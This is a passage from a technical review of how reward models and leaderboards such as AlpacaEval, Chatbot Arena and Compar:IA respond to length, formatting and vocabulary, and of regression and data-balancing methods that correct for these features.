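| Simplified rewrite | $r + p$ |

Comparing the complex rewrite with the original gives $e + p + h$, and comparing the two rewrites gives $e + h$. The second rewrite removes the effect of polish, $p$, which is the same in both directions, but not the effect of length, $h$, which accompanies complexity. Reber and colleagues assume that the rewriter's unwanted changes don't depend on the direction of the rewrite. They also assume that the effects add up, so that polish adds as much reward to a complex response as to a plain one.

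#### Results on real reward models

Reber and colleagues applied the method to several leading reward models of the time. They found much smaller effects of length, complexity and helpfulness when they rewrote responses than when they compared existing ones. They suggest that reported length bias may be mainly an artefact of comparing existing responses.

That conclusion is too strong, because the length differences may not be the same size in the two methods. Existing responses can differ by hundreds of words, but a rewriter told only to make a response longer may add just one sentence. A small effect could therefore mean that the reward model hardly uses length or that the rewrites hardly changed it. Testers should record the length of both rewrites and report the effect per doubling of length. They should also report the effects of lengthening short responses and shortening long ones separately,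 since Reber and colleagues found that effects could differ substantially depending on the starting point.

The rewriting test also covers two models from the RM-Bench table, FsfairX and OffsetBias-RM-8B. The second was designed to correct several biases in the first, including length bias, and its hard accuracy is about seven points higher. On this test, its improvement on length is smaller than it first appears, and the correction may have introduced a penalty for complexity, which an accuracy score alone would not reveal.

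### Comparing reward models with people

The effect of length on the score is a bias only if it is larger than good judgement would justify. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) therefore showed the same counterfactual pairs to reward models and to people. They studied five features: length, structure (mainly the use of lists), jargon, sycophancy and vagueness.

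GPT-4o answered 100 questions for each feature. It then rewrote each answer to strengthen the feature and rewrote the result to weaken it again, a procedure that follows RATE. Four reward models with 2 to 27 billion parameters, all trained on the Skywork dataset, scored both rewrites. Three people also judged each pair, and the majority decided. The questions for vagueness concerned research on language technology, and three of the paper's authors judged those pairs.

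Let $\Delta s_i$ be the score of the version with more of the feature minus the score of the other version in pair $i$. Let $h_i$ be 1 if most people preferred the version with more of the feature and 0 otherwise, and let $\mathbb{1}[\Delta s_i > 0]$ be 1 if the reward model preferred it and 0 otherwise. Over $N$ pairs, the paper defines

$$\text{skew} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}[\Delta s_i > 0], \qquad \text{miscalibration} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \big|\,\mathbb{1}[\Delta s_i > 0] - h_i\,\big|.$$

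Skew is how often the model prefers the response with more of the feature, and miscalibration is how often it disagrees with the human majority. A good model's skew should be close to that of people, which need not be 50% because people may have good reasons to like or dislike a feature.

| Feature | Reward models' skew | People's skew |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 60.1% | 33.7% |
| Structure | 89.5% | About the same |
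| Jargon | 47.5% | 20.9% |
| Sycophancy | Somewhat below people's | About 50% |
| Vagueness | About 61% | Much lower |

The models' choices differed from the human majority's in 39.4% of cases overall, and in more than half of cases for jargon and vagueness. Bharadwaj and colleagues also correlated the difference in each feature between responses with the choices made by models and people. The average correlation was +0.36 for reward models and −0.12 for people, so responses with more of a feature tended to get higher rewards, but people were slightly less likely to choose them.

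#### Reading the disagreement rates

Of the features the study tested, jargon is the closest to lexical complexity. Overall, the reward models were roughly indifferent to it, with a skew of 47.5%, although people usually rejected it. A model that chose at random would also disagree with people half the time. This is a problem for developers because the reward models would do little to discourage needless jargon.

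Miscalibration also depends on how reliable the human verdicts are. The paper's measure of agreement counts a unanimous verdict as 1 and a two-to-one verdict as two-thirds. Three people choosing at random between two options would average 75% (somewhat less if they sometimes chose a tie). Agreement was 71.9% for length, 77.3% for jargon and 85.7% for vagueness. For length, the verdict on a single pair may therefore be little better than chance, and even a model that matched average human preferences would often differ from it.

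The skews are safer to compare because they average over many pairs. People's skew for jargon corresponds to 19 of the 91 pairs with a clear majority, which gives a margin of error of about eight points, smaller than the 27-point gap between the models and people.

#### The imbalance in the training data

To look for the source of these preferences, Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 pairs from the reward models' training data. When only one response was structured, the annotators had chosen it 65.5% of the time. When only one contained jargon, they had chosen it 54.4% of the time.

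The chosen responses in the training data contained jargon slightly more often, but people rejected the version with jargon in about four-fifths of the controlled pairs. This may be because jargon in ordinary responses often comes with expert content, whereas the rewriter added it to answers that didn't need it. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest another explanation, that people notice a feature more when little else differs. The reward models' skew of 47.5% lies between the two human figures, as one would expect if the models had learned from the training data that jargon goes with good answers but could not fully tell when it was useful. The percentages alone can't establish this. Bharadwaj and colleagues then retrained the models on preference data that included counterfactual pairs.

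### Isolating vocabulary and syntax

The study's jargon pairs also show how hard it is to change vocabulary alone. In one example, a nine-word sentence about exercise, blood pressure and weight becomes a fifteen-word sentence about "hemodynamic homeostasis" and "adipocyte lipolysis". The new sentence also uses rarer words and adds a biological mechanism absent from the original. Only the vagueness instructions called for the two versions to be about equal in length. If other jargon rewrites also added words, the measured effect of jargon includes an effect of length, which rewriting twice does not remove.

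The same problem would affect syntax. A rewriter asked for more complex sentences will probably add conjunctions and qualifications, and one asked for simpler sentences may drop details. None of these studies changed lexical diversity or syntactic complexity while holding length constant. Reber and colleagues came closest by testing a complexity attribute, but it is based on raters' overall impressions, which can combine vocabulary, sentence structure and depth of content.

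Narrower edits would help because the tester knows what they change, though they test a smaller change than a free rewrite does. To raise lexical diversity in a medical answer that repeats "doctor", a rewriter could replace some uses with "physician", which keeps the word count the same and barely changes the meaning. To vary syntax, it could join two short sentences with "and" or split a long one at a conjunction, which changes sentence length but keeps nearly all the words.

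Testers should then measure length, MATTR, mean sentence length and dependency length in both versions, and discard pairs in which anything but the target has changed much. People should check a sample for changes in meaning. Testers should start with enough pairs to allow for discards. With 100 pairs, a skew near 50% has a margin of error of about ten points, and reducing that to three takes about 1,000 pairs. Testers should also report the average score difference, since skew doesn't measure its size. A reward model could score the more varied wording slightly higher in 60% of pairs and much lower in the rest, in which case the plainer wording would have the higher average score.

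## Adjusting for surface features when analysing votes and ranking models

Researchers who analyse existing votes usually adjust for surface features with a regression. Testers can rewrite a response and score it again, but repeating 100,000 votes with rewritten answers is impractical. In a preference dataset, the regression estimates what raters reward, and on a leaderboard it estimates how models would rank if their answers were equally long and similarly presented.

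### A term for each model and each feature

Leaderboards based on votes use the Bradley–Terry model with one strength per language model. The adjusted version adds the differences between the two answers:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma\Big(\beta_A - \beta_B + \sum_f \gamma_f\, \Delta_f\Big).$$

Here $\beta$ is a model's strength, $\Delta_f$ is the difference in feature $f$, usually measured in standard deviations, and $\gamma_f$ is the weight on that feature. One logistic regression estimates all the strengths and weights together. Ranking models by $\beta$ alone amounts to predicting contests in which every feature difference is zero.

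Suppose model A beats model B 65% of the time when A's answer is one standard deviation longer, and 55% of the time when it is one standard deviation shorter. The log odds are 0.62 and 0.20. Their midpoint, 0.41, is the difference in strength, and half the gap between them, 0.21, is the weight on length. If A writes the longer answer in 90% of contests, its raw win rate is 64%, but adjusting to equal length lowers it to 60%.

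Studies often report a weight as a percentage change in the odds, $e^{\gamma}-1$, which is easy to mistake for a change in the win rate. If a feature raises the odds by 16.8%, a 50% win rate rises to $1.168/2.168$, or about 54%, and an 80% win rate rises to only 82.4%.

### Length-Controlled AlpacaEval

The AlpacaEval benchmark has 805 instructions. A GPT-4 Turbo judge compares each answer from the tested model with one from a baseline model, also GPT-4 Turbo, and gives the probability that the tested model's answer is better. The average of these probabilities is the model's win rate. Developers could raise it simply by making their models wordier, so Dubois and colleagues fitted a regression with three terms to the judge's preferences:

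$$\sigma\Big(\underbrace{\theta_m-\theta_b}_{\text{model}} + \underbrace{\phi_m \tanh\frac{L_m-L_b}{s}}_{\text{length}} + \underbrace{(\psi_m-\psi_b)\,d_x}_{\text{instruction}}\Big).$$

The subscripts $m$ and $b$ stand for the tested model and the baseline, $L$ is the length of an answer, $s$ is the standard deviation of the length differences, and $d_x$ is the difficulty of instruction $x$. The tanh function gives extra length diminishing returns. It reaches 0.76 at a difference of one standard deviation and 0.96 at two, and stays below 1. To get the length-controlled win rate, Dubois and colleagues set the length term to zero and average the predictions over all instructions.

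Length-Controlled AlpacaEval tested its correction by asking models to be as concise as possible or to give as much detail as possible. The baseline model's win rate against its own answers to the standard prompt ranged from 22.9% to 64.3% before the correction and from 41.9% to 51.6% after it. For weaker models, the range narrowed mainly in relative terms. Claude 2.1 went from 9.2–24.4% to 18.2–30.3%, so the gap shrank only from 15.2 to 12.1 percentage points, but the highest rate fell from 2.7 times the lowest to 1.7 times. Some of the remaining difference may be deserved, since a very concise answer can leave out something useful.

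A developer can also exploit the correction by cutting most of a model's answers down to a few characters and keeping only the good ones that are about as long as the baseline's. Short answers then nearly always lose, so the regression attributes the losses to length and predicts a high win rate at equal length. When Dubois and colleagues did this to GPT-4's answers, the raw win rate was 3.7%, but the length-controlled one was 25.9%. To guard against this, they add a small penalty on large values of $\phi_m$, which makes the regression explain poor results through the model term first. The penalty lowered the length-controlled win rate to 12.2% and barely affected unmanipulated entries, but the truncated answers still gained 8.5 points from the correction.

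Correcting AlpacaEval for length raised its rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on human votes, from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models. This suggests that AlpacaEval's GPT-4 judge rewarded length more than the voters did. The higher correlation doesn't show that the corrected ranking is free of length bias, because the voters may also have favoured longer responses.

### Style control on Chatbot Arena

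On Chatbot Arena, users put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. In August 2024 its operators added a similar correction, called style control. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) describes a regression with four features: length in tokens and the numbers of Markdown headers, bold phrases and lists. For each feature, it divides the difference between the two answers' values by their sum, then standardises the result.

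Length had a weight of 0.249, so an answer one standard deviation longer had 28% higher odds of winning, or a 56% chance if the two answers were otherwise evenly matched. The weights on the three formatting features were between 0.019 and 0.031. LMSYS concluded that length was the dominant factor and formatting was secondary.

Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 14th after correcting for length alone, to 8th after correcting for formatting alone, and to 10th after correcting for both. Correcting for both also lowered GPT-4o mini from 6th to 11th and Grok-2 mini from 6th to 18th. How far a model moves depends on the feature weights and on how unusual the model's style is, so a feature with a small weight can still greatly affect the rank of a model that rarely uses it.

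Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, still uses this method and publishes its text, vision, search and document rankings both with and without style control. Its ranking code is open source, and LMArena's *Arena-Rank* describes how the code extends the Bradley–Terry model with extra features. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* adds an answer's emoji count and emotional tone to the controls. For another leaderboard, Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) controls for length, Markdown and the time an answer takes to load.

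The weights may not carry over from one kind of task to another. According to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, Arena made the ordinary Bradley–Terry model the default for its search leaderboard again in August 2025 because style affected votes on search answers differently from votes on ordinary chat.

In May 2026, Arena added two more terms when it began counting votes from battles that interrupt an ordinary chat. One corrects for an advantage to the answer shown on the left, and the other for an advantage to models from the same company as the model that wrote the earlier turns. Correcting for screen position is easier to justify than correcting for length, because an answer's position on the screen doesn't affect its quality.

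### The Compar:IA votes

The most detailed application of this method to vocabulary and sentence structure is the September 2026 study of votes on the French site Compar:IA. Zilinskas and colleagues dropped ties and reconstructed each answer as it stood when the user voted, without hidden reasoning or later turns. Their joint model covers 127,092 votes on 116 language models, with a term for each model and thirteen features:

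| Feature | Change in odds per standard deviation |
|---|---|
| MATTR, 50-token window | +16.8% |
| Bold phrases | +11.0% |
| Length in tokens | +8.3% |
| Headers | +6.8% |
| Coleman–Liau readability | +3.4% |
| Emojis | +3.3% |
| Code blocks | +2.4% |
| Mean sentence length | +2.3% |
| Lists | +1.7% |
| Kandel–Moles readability | −0.8% |
| Share of long sentences | −3.6% |
| Flesch–Kincaid readability | −3.7% |
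| TTR | −26.3% |

The 95% intervals are 14.9% to 18.9% for MATTR, 8.8% to 13.6% for bold and 5.7% to 10.6% for length. The figures for lists, mean sentence length, Kandel–Moles and Flesch–Kincaid are not statistically significant. Zilinskas and colleagues don't interpret the Coleman–Liau result because the three readability formulas overlap heavily. The share of long sentences has a small but significant negative weight, which is the only sign that sentence structure matters. None of the features comes from a grammatical parse, so the study doesn't test dependency length or tree depth.

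These effects are modest. On the site's rating scale, where a 400-point gap means tenfold odds, a difference of one standard deviation in MATTR corresponds to about 27 points. Using all thirteen features raised the share of votes that the model classified correctly to 64.2%, from 63.5% with formatting alone.

#### Checks on vocabulary

The figure was +12.7% with MTLD instead of MATTR. For MATTR, it was +11.7% without common function words and +13.3% without capitalised words, a rough way of excluding names. The result therefore doesn't depend on one measure or on names alone, though Zilinskas and colleagues warn that technical vocabulary may still contribute.

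Splitting the votes at the median answer length made a large difference:

| Feature | Shorter answers | Longer answers |
|---|---|---|
| MATTR | +4.5% | +16.5% |
| Length | +44.6% | +6.3% |

Extra length is associated with winning mostly when the answers are short, as one would expect if short answers often leave something out. This difference between short and long answers may also help explain why Chen and colleagues found no weight on lexical diversity in the PRISM ratings, since the PRISM answers were much shorter than the French ones (median 691 tokens).

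Restricting the analysis to randomly paired models barely changed the figures for MATTR (+16.0%) and bold (+12.4%), but lowered the figure for length to +5.0%. The data don't identify users, so the intervals can't account for one person casting many votes.

The weight on bold also varied with the number of user turns. In the joint model, it fell from +15.8% in conversations with one user turn to +3.1% in longer ones, while the weight on MATTR fell only from +16.2% to +13.7%. Bold may help most when voters have little other information to judge by. But users choose whether to continue a conversation, so the two groups may differ in other ways.

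#### What happened to the ranking

The full adjustment moved 36 of the 116 models by ten or more places. GPT-OSS-120B, whose answers are heavily formatted, fell 48 places, and the more concise GPT-5.3 rose 43. The site's public leaderboard, which applies its own style control by default, showed similar shifts in July 2026. Turning the control on moved GPT-5.3 from 47th to 1st and Mistral Medium 2508 from 2nd to 28th.

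Zilinskas and colleagues compared the raw and adjusted rankings with benchmarks that don't use votes. The broadest was the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests and covered 38 of the models. Its rank correlation with the raw ranking was 0.72. Adjusting for formatting lowered the correlation to 0.70, and adjusting for all thirteen features lowered it to 0.64.

The formatting adjustment lowered the correlation with all seven benchmarks examined, and the full adjustment lowered it with six. This evidence is weaker than it seems because the seven comparisons share many of the same models, and the 95% interval for every change includes zero. Some of the models that moved furthest, including GPT-5.3, were also missing from the Epoch comparison. But the results do not support the idea that adjusted rankings measure capability better.

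A benchmark of hard science questions is also an imperfect standard for everyday answers in French. Good organisation can make a response better for its reader, but such benchmarks don't measure organisation.

### What can go wrong with the coefficients

#### Features that occur together

Longer answers tend to have more headers, lists and bold text. The regression has to divide the credit for their shared association with winning, and the division depends on which other features it includes. In the Compar:IA model with formatting alone, Zilinskas and colleagues entered each feature by itself and then all five together:

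| Feature | Alone | With the other formatting features |
|---|---|---|
| Bold | +27.0% | +19.0% |
| Headers | +22.3% | +9.1% |
| Lists | +16.8% | +6.6% |

According to the joint estimates, an answer one standard deviation higher on length, lexical diversity and syntactic complexity has 38% higher odds of winning. Multiplying the separate estimates would overstate this as 81%, because each one includes part of the same association. Similarly, adding length to Chatbot Arena's regression reduced the weight on lists from 0.111 to 0.031.

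When features are correlated, an insignificant coefficient is poor evidence that a feature has no effect. If two features correlate at 0.9, the standard error on each coefficient is about 2.3 times what it would be if they were uncorrelated. Their combined effect is usually estimated much more precisely, so analysts should test overlapping features as a group before they dismiss any of them.

#### TTR's false signal

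Zilinskas and colleagues warn against reading the −26.3% for TTR as evidence that French voters dislike varied vocabulary, since TTR falls as an answer gets longer. The +16.8% for MATTR, taken at face value, would mean that they like it. The regression includes length only as a raw difference in tokens. Because TTR falls quickly at first and then more slowly, TTR can capture diminishing returns to length that the raw difference misses.

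This could also inflate the coefficient for MATTR. Suppose voters reward only the logarithm of length, $\ell$, with a weight of 0.30, and pay no attention to vocabulary. Let $m$ be MATTR, uncorrelated with length, and let TTR be $t = 0.6m - 0.8\ell$, with every variable scaled to a variance of 1. A regression that contains $t$ and $m$ but not $\ell$ can still fit the votes perfectly, because

$$0.30\,\ell = 0.225\,m - 0.375\,t.$$

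It would show 25% higher odds for MATTR and 31% lower odds for TTR, although no voter cared about either.

The real regression has a length term that should absorb some of this effect, so the example doesn't prove that the MATTR result is false. But the checks with MTLD and the other variants left the rest of the model unchanged, so TTR stayed in. A version with log length and no TTR would be more convincing. Until someone fits one, the +16.8% estimate is weaker evidence of a preference for varied vocabulary than its narrow interval suggests.

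#### Model identity and style

If model A's answers were always longer than other models' by the same amount, no regression could separate the model's strength from the effect of its length. The feature weights therefore have to be estimated from answers that differ from a model's usual ones. In the Compar:IA data, leaving out the model terms raises the estimated effect of bold text from +11.0% to +29.1%. As with sentence length and lexical diversity, the larger estimate includes other differences between models.

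Question type may confound the smaller number. A model may use more bold than usual because the question calls for a structured answer, and it may also be better at such questions. The adjusted ranking also applies a weight learned from these small departures from a model's usual use of bold to the much larger and more constant differences between models. GPT-OSS-120B's fall of 48 places depends on this extrapolation.

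#### Controlling for a mediator

When length is a mediator, adjusting for it also removes credit for better content. LMSYS gives the example of reasoning questions, where writing out the steps can make an answer both longer and better. Formatting can work the same way, because headings help a reader find the relevant part of a long answer.

In the Compar:IA data, the change in a model's rating after the formatting adjustment had a correlation of −0.98 with its average use of formatting. This confirms that the adjustment did what its formula specifies, but the correlation would look the same whether the formatting had misled voters or helped them, so the size of a model's fall doesn't show which happened. Zilinskas and colleagues therefore describe the adjusted ranking as a test of how sensitive the results are to presentation, not as a corrected measure of quality.

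### Comparing answers of similar length

Analysts can also compare only pairs of answers that are similar in length. This avoids having to choose a formula for the effect of length, such as the tanh in AlpacaEval. But it requires enough such pairs, and it becomes impractical when analysts have to match many features at once.

A simple length adjustment gives equal weight to a model's win rates on two groups of answers, those longer than the baseline's and those shorter. If a model writes the longer answer for 790 of 805 instructions, the other 15 determine half of its score. Dubois and colleagues found this method easy to exploit. Their truncation attack raised the win rate by 40.8 points under this method and by 8.5 points under the guarded regression.

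#### AdapAlpaca

Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, instead match the baseline answer's length to that of the tested model's answer. For their benchmark, AdapAlpaca, GPT-4 wrote five reference answers to each AlpacaEval instruction, one in each 200-word range from 0–200 to 800–1,000. The judge compares a model's answer with the reference from the same range.

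They split the quality that a judge perceives into desirability and information mass. Desirability covers properties such as correctness, consistency and lack of toxicity, and doesn't depend on length. Information mass is the amount of information in the answer. They measure it with conditional entropy, which is roughly how unpredictable the text is given the question. They argue that length affects preferences mainly by adding information.

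Two experiments showed that the GPT-4 judge didn't reward every kind of extra length. Repeating GPT-4's answer three times added length but no information, and the repeated version won less than half of its comparisons with the original. Answers full of broad, unrelated detail also lost. Asking for more detail without lowering desirability raised the win rate, while asking for brevity lowered it. But conditional entropy can't distinguish useful information from irrelevant information, so a higher value doesn't by itself justify a higher win rate.

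Hu and colleagues also asked people to judge three versions of GPT-4's answers. The "enhanced" version came from a prompt that asked for detailed, relevant and logical answers:

| Version | People, usual references | Length-controlled AlpacaEval | People, matched references | GPT-4 judge, matched references |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 10.8% | 35.2% | 29.6% | 28.4% |
| Detailed | 61.6% | 54.1% | 56.0% | 55.4% |
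| Enhanced | 66.7% | 49.4% | 58.9% | 57.8% |

The length-controlled win rate estimates what would happen if the answers were equally long, so it should be compared with the results from people who saw matched references. By that comparison, it is off by 5.7 points on average. The largest error, 9.5 points, is for the enhanced answers, where the regression may have attributed better content to length. Hu and colleagues conclude that the length-controlled win rate is badly misaligned with people because the first two columns of percentages differ by 16 points on average. That comparison isn't fair, because the people in the first column saw answers of different lengths.

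With matched references, the GPT-4 judge's results were within about a point of people's in all three cases. But matching has drawbacks. Two answers of 210 and 390 words count as equally long, and a reference that GPT-4 wrote to a required length of 800 words may be worse than one it wrote freely. Like the regression, matching removes credit for useful extra information.

AdapAlpaca can still show roughly how much of an improvement depends on length. After DPO, the TÜLU 2 models' answers grew from about 190 words to about 275, and their AlpacaEval win rates rose by 4.7, 6.5 and 8.3 points at 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. Most of the improvement remained against length-matched references, where the gains were 3.2, 5.1 and 7.0 points.

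#### A length check on small samples

Fakharzadehjahromy, Wiman and colleagues (2026), in *SAGA*, needed a length check because they had deliberately rewarded a complexity feature. They trained language models to write better Danish, Norwegian and Icelandic, using an automatic reward in place of human preferences. For Danish and Norwegian, the reward for a text with at least one validly parsed sentence was

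$$R = 0.5 + 0.5\,(0.5c + 0.3d + 0.2m),$$

where $c$ is the share of sentences that parse correctly, $d$ is the average depth of their dependency trees divided by five (with a maximum of 1), and $m$ is MATTR. Each extra level of depth, up to five, adds 0.03. The Icelandic reward used a parser's own score instead of depth.

Deeper sentences are usually longer, so people might have preferred the trained model's text for its length. In 42 Danish pairs, its continuations of a sentence averaged 13.0 words, against 10.2 for the original model, and people preferred them in 70% of the judgements that weren't ties. Fakharzadehjahromy and colleagues then looked only at the 14 pairs in which the trained model's text was not longer, and found that people preferred it in 76% of those judgements. In Icelandic, people preferred it 77% of the time in 19 such pairs, against 78% overall.

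This simple check makes greater length an unlikely explanation for the preference. But 14 pairs are too few for a precise estimate, and they aren't a random sample. If the original model writes more when it rambles, keeping only the pairs where its response was at least as long would favour the trained model. The check also can't show whether people liked deeper sentences, because the training rewarded correct grammar and varied vocabulary at the same time.

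### What to report

Zilinskas and colleagues recommend publishing raw and adjusted rankings side by side. A study should also show how the results change as features enter the regression:

| Regression | What it adds |
|---|---|
| Model terms only | The raw ranking |
| Model terms and length | The effect of adjusting for length alone |
| Model terms, length and formatting | How much of the length coefficient overlaps with formatting |
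| Model terms and all features | Whether vocabulary or syntax matters once the rest is constant |
| All features, no model terms | How much of each association comes from differences between models |

Regressions that adjust for different features should all use the same votes. Measures of vocabulary and syntax are missing for some short answers, and requiring them reduced the Compar:IA sample by about 10,000 votes. If the sample changes along with the features, a reader can't tell which change affected a coefficient. Researchers should also choose the regressions before they see the rankings, because if they try enough versions, they can find one that raises almost any model they favour.

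A study should define each feature exactly enough for someone else to compute it, including the tokenizer, the MATTR window and any cap on extreme values. It should also give the size of one standard deviation in words or another natural unit. For example, Chatbot Arena's 28% higher odds for length can't be compared with Compar:IA's 8.3%, because the first figure is for a relative difference in length and the second for a raw difference in tokens, and the two regressions control for different features. Without these details, a reader could mistake the gap for a difference between English-speaking and French voters.

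## Changing the preference data

A developer who finds that a reward model depends on a surface feature can change the preference pairs without changing the rest of the training. The cheapest methods drop or recombine existing pairs, while the expensive ones require new responses and people to check them. A feature can gain weight in the reward model because its average differs between chosen and rejected responses, or because it correlates with real quality. Most of these methods mainly target the difference in averages.

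### Balancing by length

Singhal and colleagues sorted pairs by length difference into bins of 10 tokens. If the chosen response was 20 tokens longer more often than it was 20 tokens shorter, they dropped pairs of the first kind until the counts matched, and they did the same for every other gap. They also tried confidence-based truncation, which keeps roughly half of the pairs, in this case those that an earlier reward model was least sure about. A further method, random pairing, borrows responses from other prompts. Each cell gives the reward model's accuracy and then its correlation with length:

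| Training data | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.5%, 0.72 | 70%, 0.55 | 80%, 0.67 |
| Balanced by length | 52.6%, −0.13 | 61.9%, −0.09 | 73.1%, 0.62 |
| Low-confidence pairs only | 58.8%, 0.67 | 59.5%, 0.31 | 77.2%, 0.57 |
| With random pairing | 62.5%, 0.35 | 72.6%, 0.37 | 80%, 0.43 |

Balancing removed the correlation between score and length on WebGPT, but the resulting model was less accurate than always choosing the longer response (55.7%). Losing length as a cue shouldn't lower accuracy that much. If scores and lengths are normally distributed, the part of the original score unrelated to length would still be right about 60% of the time. Lost data is also an unlikely explanation, since balancing a dataset in which the longer response wins 55.7% of pairs can require removing as few as 11% of them. The published results don't show what else lowered the accuracy.

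Balancing the preference data removes only the length bias that comes from differences in average length. The slightly negative correlations on WebGPT and Stack are consistent with the theory, which predicts a penalty on length when longer responses really are better.

RLCD's result is harder to explain because its correlation barely moved. Responses may be long for different reasons in the training pairs and the test set. RLCD's rejected responses came from a model instructed to be, for example, unhelpful, so a long one may ramble, whereas the longer of two ordinary responses may have more detail. A reward model that learned from the balanced pairs to reward detail would then still favour longer test responses. Singhal and colleagues conclude more generally that reward models remain vulnerable to easy features even after balancing.

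The effect on the final language model also varied. On Stack, PPO with the balanced reward model produced responses of 148 tokens, shorter than the starting model's 203, and they won 57% of comparisons with responses from standard PPO. On RLCD, balancing lowered the average length from 94 tokens to 82, but the responses won only 44% of comparisons.

#### Balancing several features

Balancing by length does not remove a vocabulary preference that is unrelated to length. If the response with the more varied vocabulary wins 60% of the time whether it is longer or shorter, it will still win 60% of the time after balancing. When other features are correlated with length, dropping pairs to balance length also shifts the averages of those features, possibly in the wrong direction.

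Balancing length, lexical diversity and syntactic complexity together requires matching each pair with one that has similar differences in the opposite direction on all three features. For example, a pair whose chosen response is longer, more varied and syntactically simpler needs a match whose chosen response is shorter, less varied and more complex. If the chosen response has the higher value on each feature in 60% of pairs, independently of the other features, matching on direction alone keeps 80% of the data for one feature and 70% for all three.

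Matching on size discards many more pairs. With 20 bins for each of the three features, there are 8,000 combinations, so 20,000 pairs would give 2.5 per combination if they spread evenly. Even if no feature favoured the chosen response, about 35% of pairs would lack a partner by chance. Matching on length alone would leave about 2% without one. A dataset the size of WebGPT can therefore support fine balancing on one feature, but balancing on three would need much coarser bins.

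### Borrowing responses from other prompts

Random pairing doesn't require measuring any feature. Singhal and colleagues took a prompt and its rejected response, and labelled that response as preferred over a winning response to a different prompt. If the prompt is about autumn leaves, a poor answer about autumn leaves is preferred over an excellent answer about tax law. The tax law answer has the style of a preferred response but is rejected because it doesn't answer the question.

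This reverses the usual difference in style. If chosen responses are on average 30 words longer than rejected ones, the chosen response in a random pair is on average 30 words shorter than the borrowed one. Adding one random pair for each original pair therefore brings the average difference in length to zero. The same holds for vocabulary, sentence structure and every other feature whose value doesn't depend on the prompt, which makes the method attractive for features that are hard to measure.

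In the 2023 tests, random pairing was the only one of these methods that lowered the correlation with length on all three datasets without reducing accuracy. But with it, PPO's responses became shorter only on WebGPT, where they went from 230 tokens to 139. They stayed the same length on Stack and grew from 94 to 112 tokens on RLCD.

#### RRM

Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RRM*, developed the idea further. (They are not the group behind RM-Bench.) Their causal diagram has two possible influences on a preference: how well a response serves its prompt, and artifacts such as length or formatting that depend on the responses alone. Ordinary pairs can't always separate the two, because both responses are always on topic. For each prompt, they therefore add the responses from two other randomly chosen examples and label the new pairs by rule:

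| Pair | Label |
|---|---|
| Both responses belong to the prompt | The original label |
| Only one belongs to the prompt | That one wins |
| Neither belongs to the prompt | Tie |

Each original pair yields 14 new ones, eight with a winner and six ties. In those eight, half the borrowed responses were winners in their original pairs and half were losers, so the average style difference is zero. The new pairs therefore dilute the original imbalance, whereas Singhal and colleagues' version reverses it.

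Most of the new pairs are too easy for a reward model to learn much from. Liu and colleagues scored a random half of them with an ordinary reward model and kept those where its predicted probability was off by at least 0.2. This filter probably favours pairs in which the off-topic response has the more attractive style, since a biased model gets those wrong. That would explain why chosen responses ended up slightly shorter than rejected ones on average, although about 60% of them were longer in the original data. Adding the filtered pairs to the original 700,000 brought the total to 2.4 million, so training took more than three times as much compute.

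They trained a 9-billion-parameter model on each dataset and compared accuracy on RewardBench:

| Category | Original data | With added pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 97.77% | 96.51% |
| Hard chat | 51.54% | 65.57% |
| Safety | 78.54% | 83.90% |
| Reasoning | 94.58% | 90.62% |
| Average | 80.61% | 84.15% |

Liu and colleagues suggest that reasoning scores fell because artifacts matter less in mathematics and code. That would explain a lack of improvement, but not a decline. The added pairs mostly reward being on topic, so they may have trained the model to give less weight to errors in on-topic answers.

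Language models trained with DPO on the new reward model's choices wrote shorter responses to AlpacaEval's prompts, averaging 1,723 characters instead of 2,416. Their length-controlled win rate rose from 33.5% to 52.5%, and their raw win rate from 41.1% to 43.3%. The ties contributed little, since without them the length-controlled rate was still 51.7% and the score on another benchmark, MT-Bench, was slightly higher.

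Liu and colleagues argue that training on the added pairs removes the causal link from artifacts to preference, but this is too strong because the original pairs are still in the data. If raters favour the longer of two on-topic answers, a flexible model can learn that preference and still ignore length when one answer is off topic. The rules can also be wrong. A refusal borrowed from another prompt may be the best response to a harmful request, but the rules rank it below any response written for that request.

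### Writing counterfactual pairs

Developers can also have a language model rewrite responses so that pairs differ in a chosen way. Kim and colleagues change a response's length while keeping its meaning by adding or removing filler, repeating or cutting redundant sentences, or paraphrasing. They also change the meaning while keeping the length by removing details or substituting different information. They count two responses as equal in length if they fall into the same fifth of the length distribution, so their lengths can still differ considerably.

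GPT-4o-mini produced about 945,000 rewrites from 50,000 pairs in which the preferred response was longer. A classifier trained to recognise equivalent meaning then discarded about 1% of the rewrites. This low rate means either that GPT-4o-mini almost always preserved the meaning or that the classifier was lenient.

To decide which pairs to correct, they had a reference reward model score the originals and the rewrites. They call it a preference flip when the model prefers a long response A to a short response B, but prefers B once A has been cut to B's length. They flagged a pair as length-biased if more than half of its comparisons flipped, which happened in 47.4% of pairs. The shortened A and the original B then became a training pair with B as the winner. A second training pair paired a response with a version of equal length but worse content. The final dataset had 412,286 pairs.

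The correction works only if the shortened response keeps everything of value. If cutting A removed a useful detail, the flip would show a preference for completeness, and the new label would penalize completeness. The labels also come from a reward model, not people.

Kim and colleagues tested the trained models on Chatbot Arena votes in which people had preferred a much shorter response. The baseline agreed with people on 24.9% of these pairs, and the same model after full fine-tuning on the new data agreed on 49.3%. Fine-tuning therefore removed a strong preference for length, but the model still did no better than chance on these pairs. Average accuracy on the first version of RewardBench was also near 50% both before (48.6%) and after (50.6%), so it provides little evidence that the method preserves general performance. A test on pairs in which people preferred the longer response would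 have helped to show whether the model had learned to judge content or had only stopped using length.

The result makes sense because both kinds of pair match the two responses in length. Training on them doesn't encourage the model to use length, but it also doesn't teach the model to give equal scores to responses with the same content and different lengths. In a model that is a weighted sum of features, a pair with no length difference can't directly change the weight on length.

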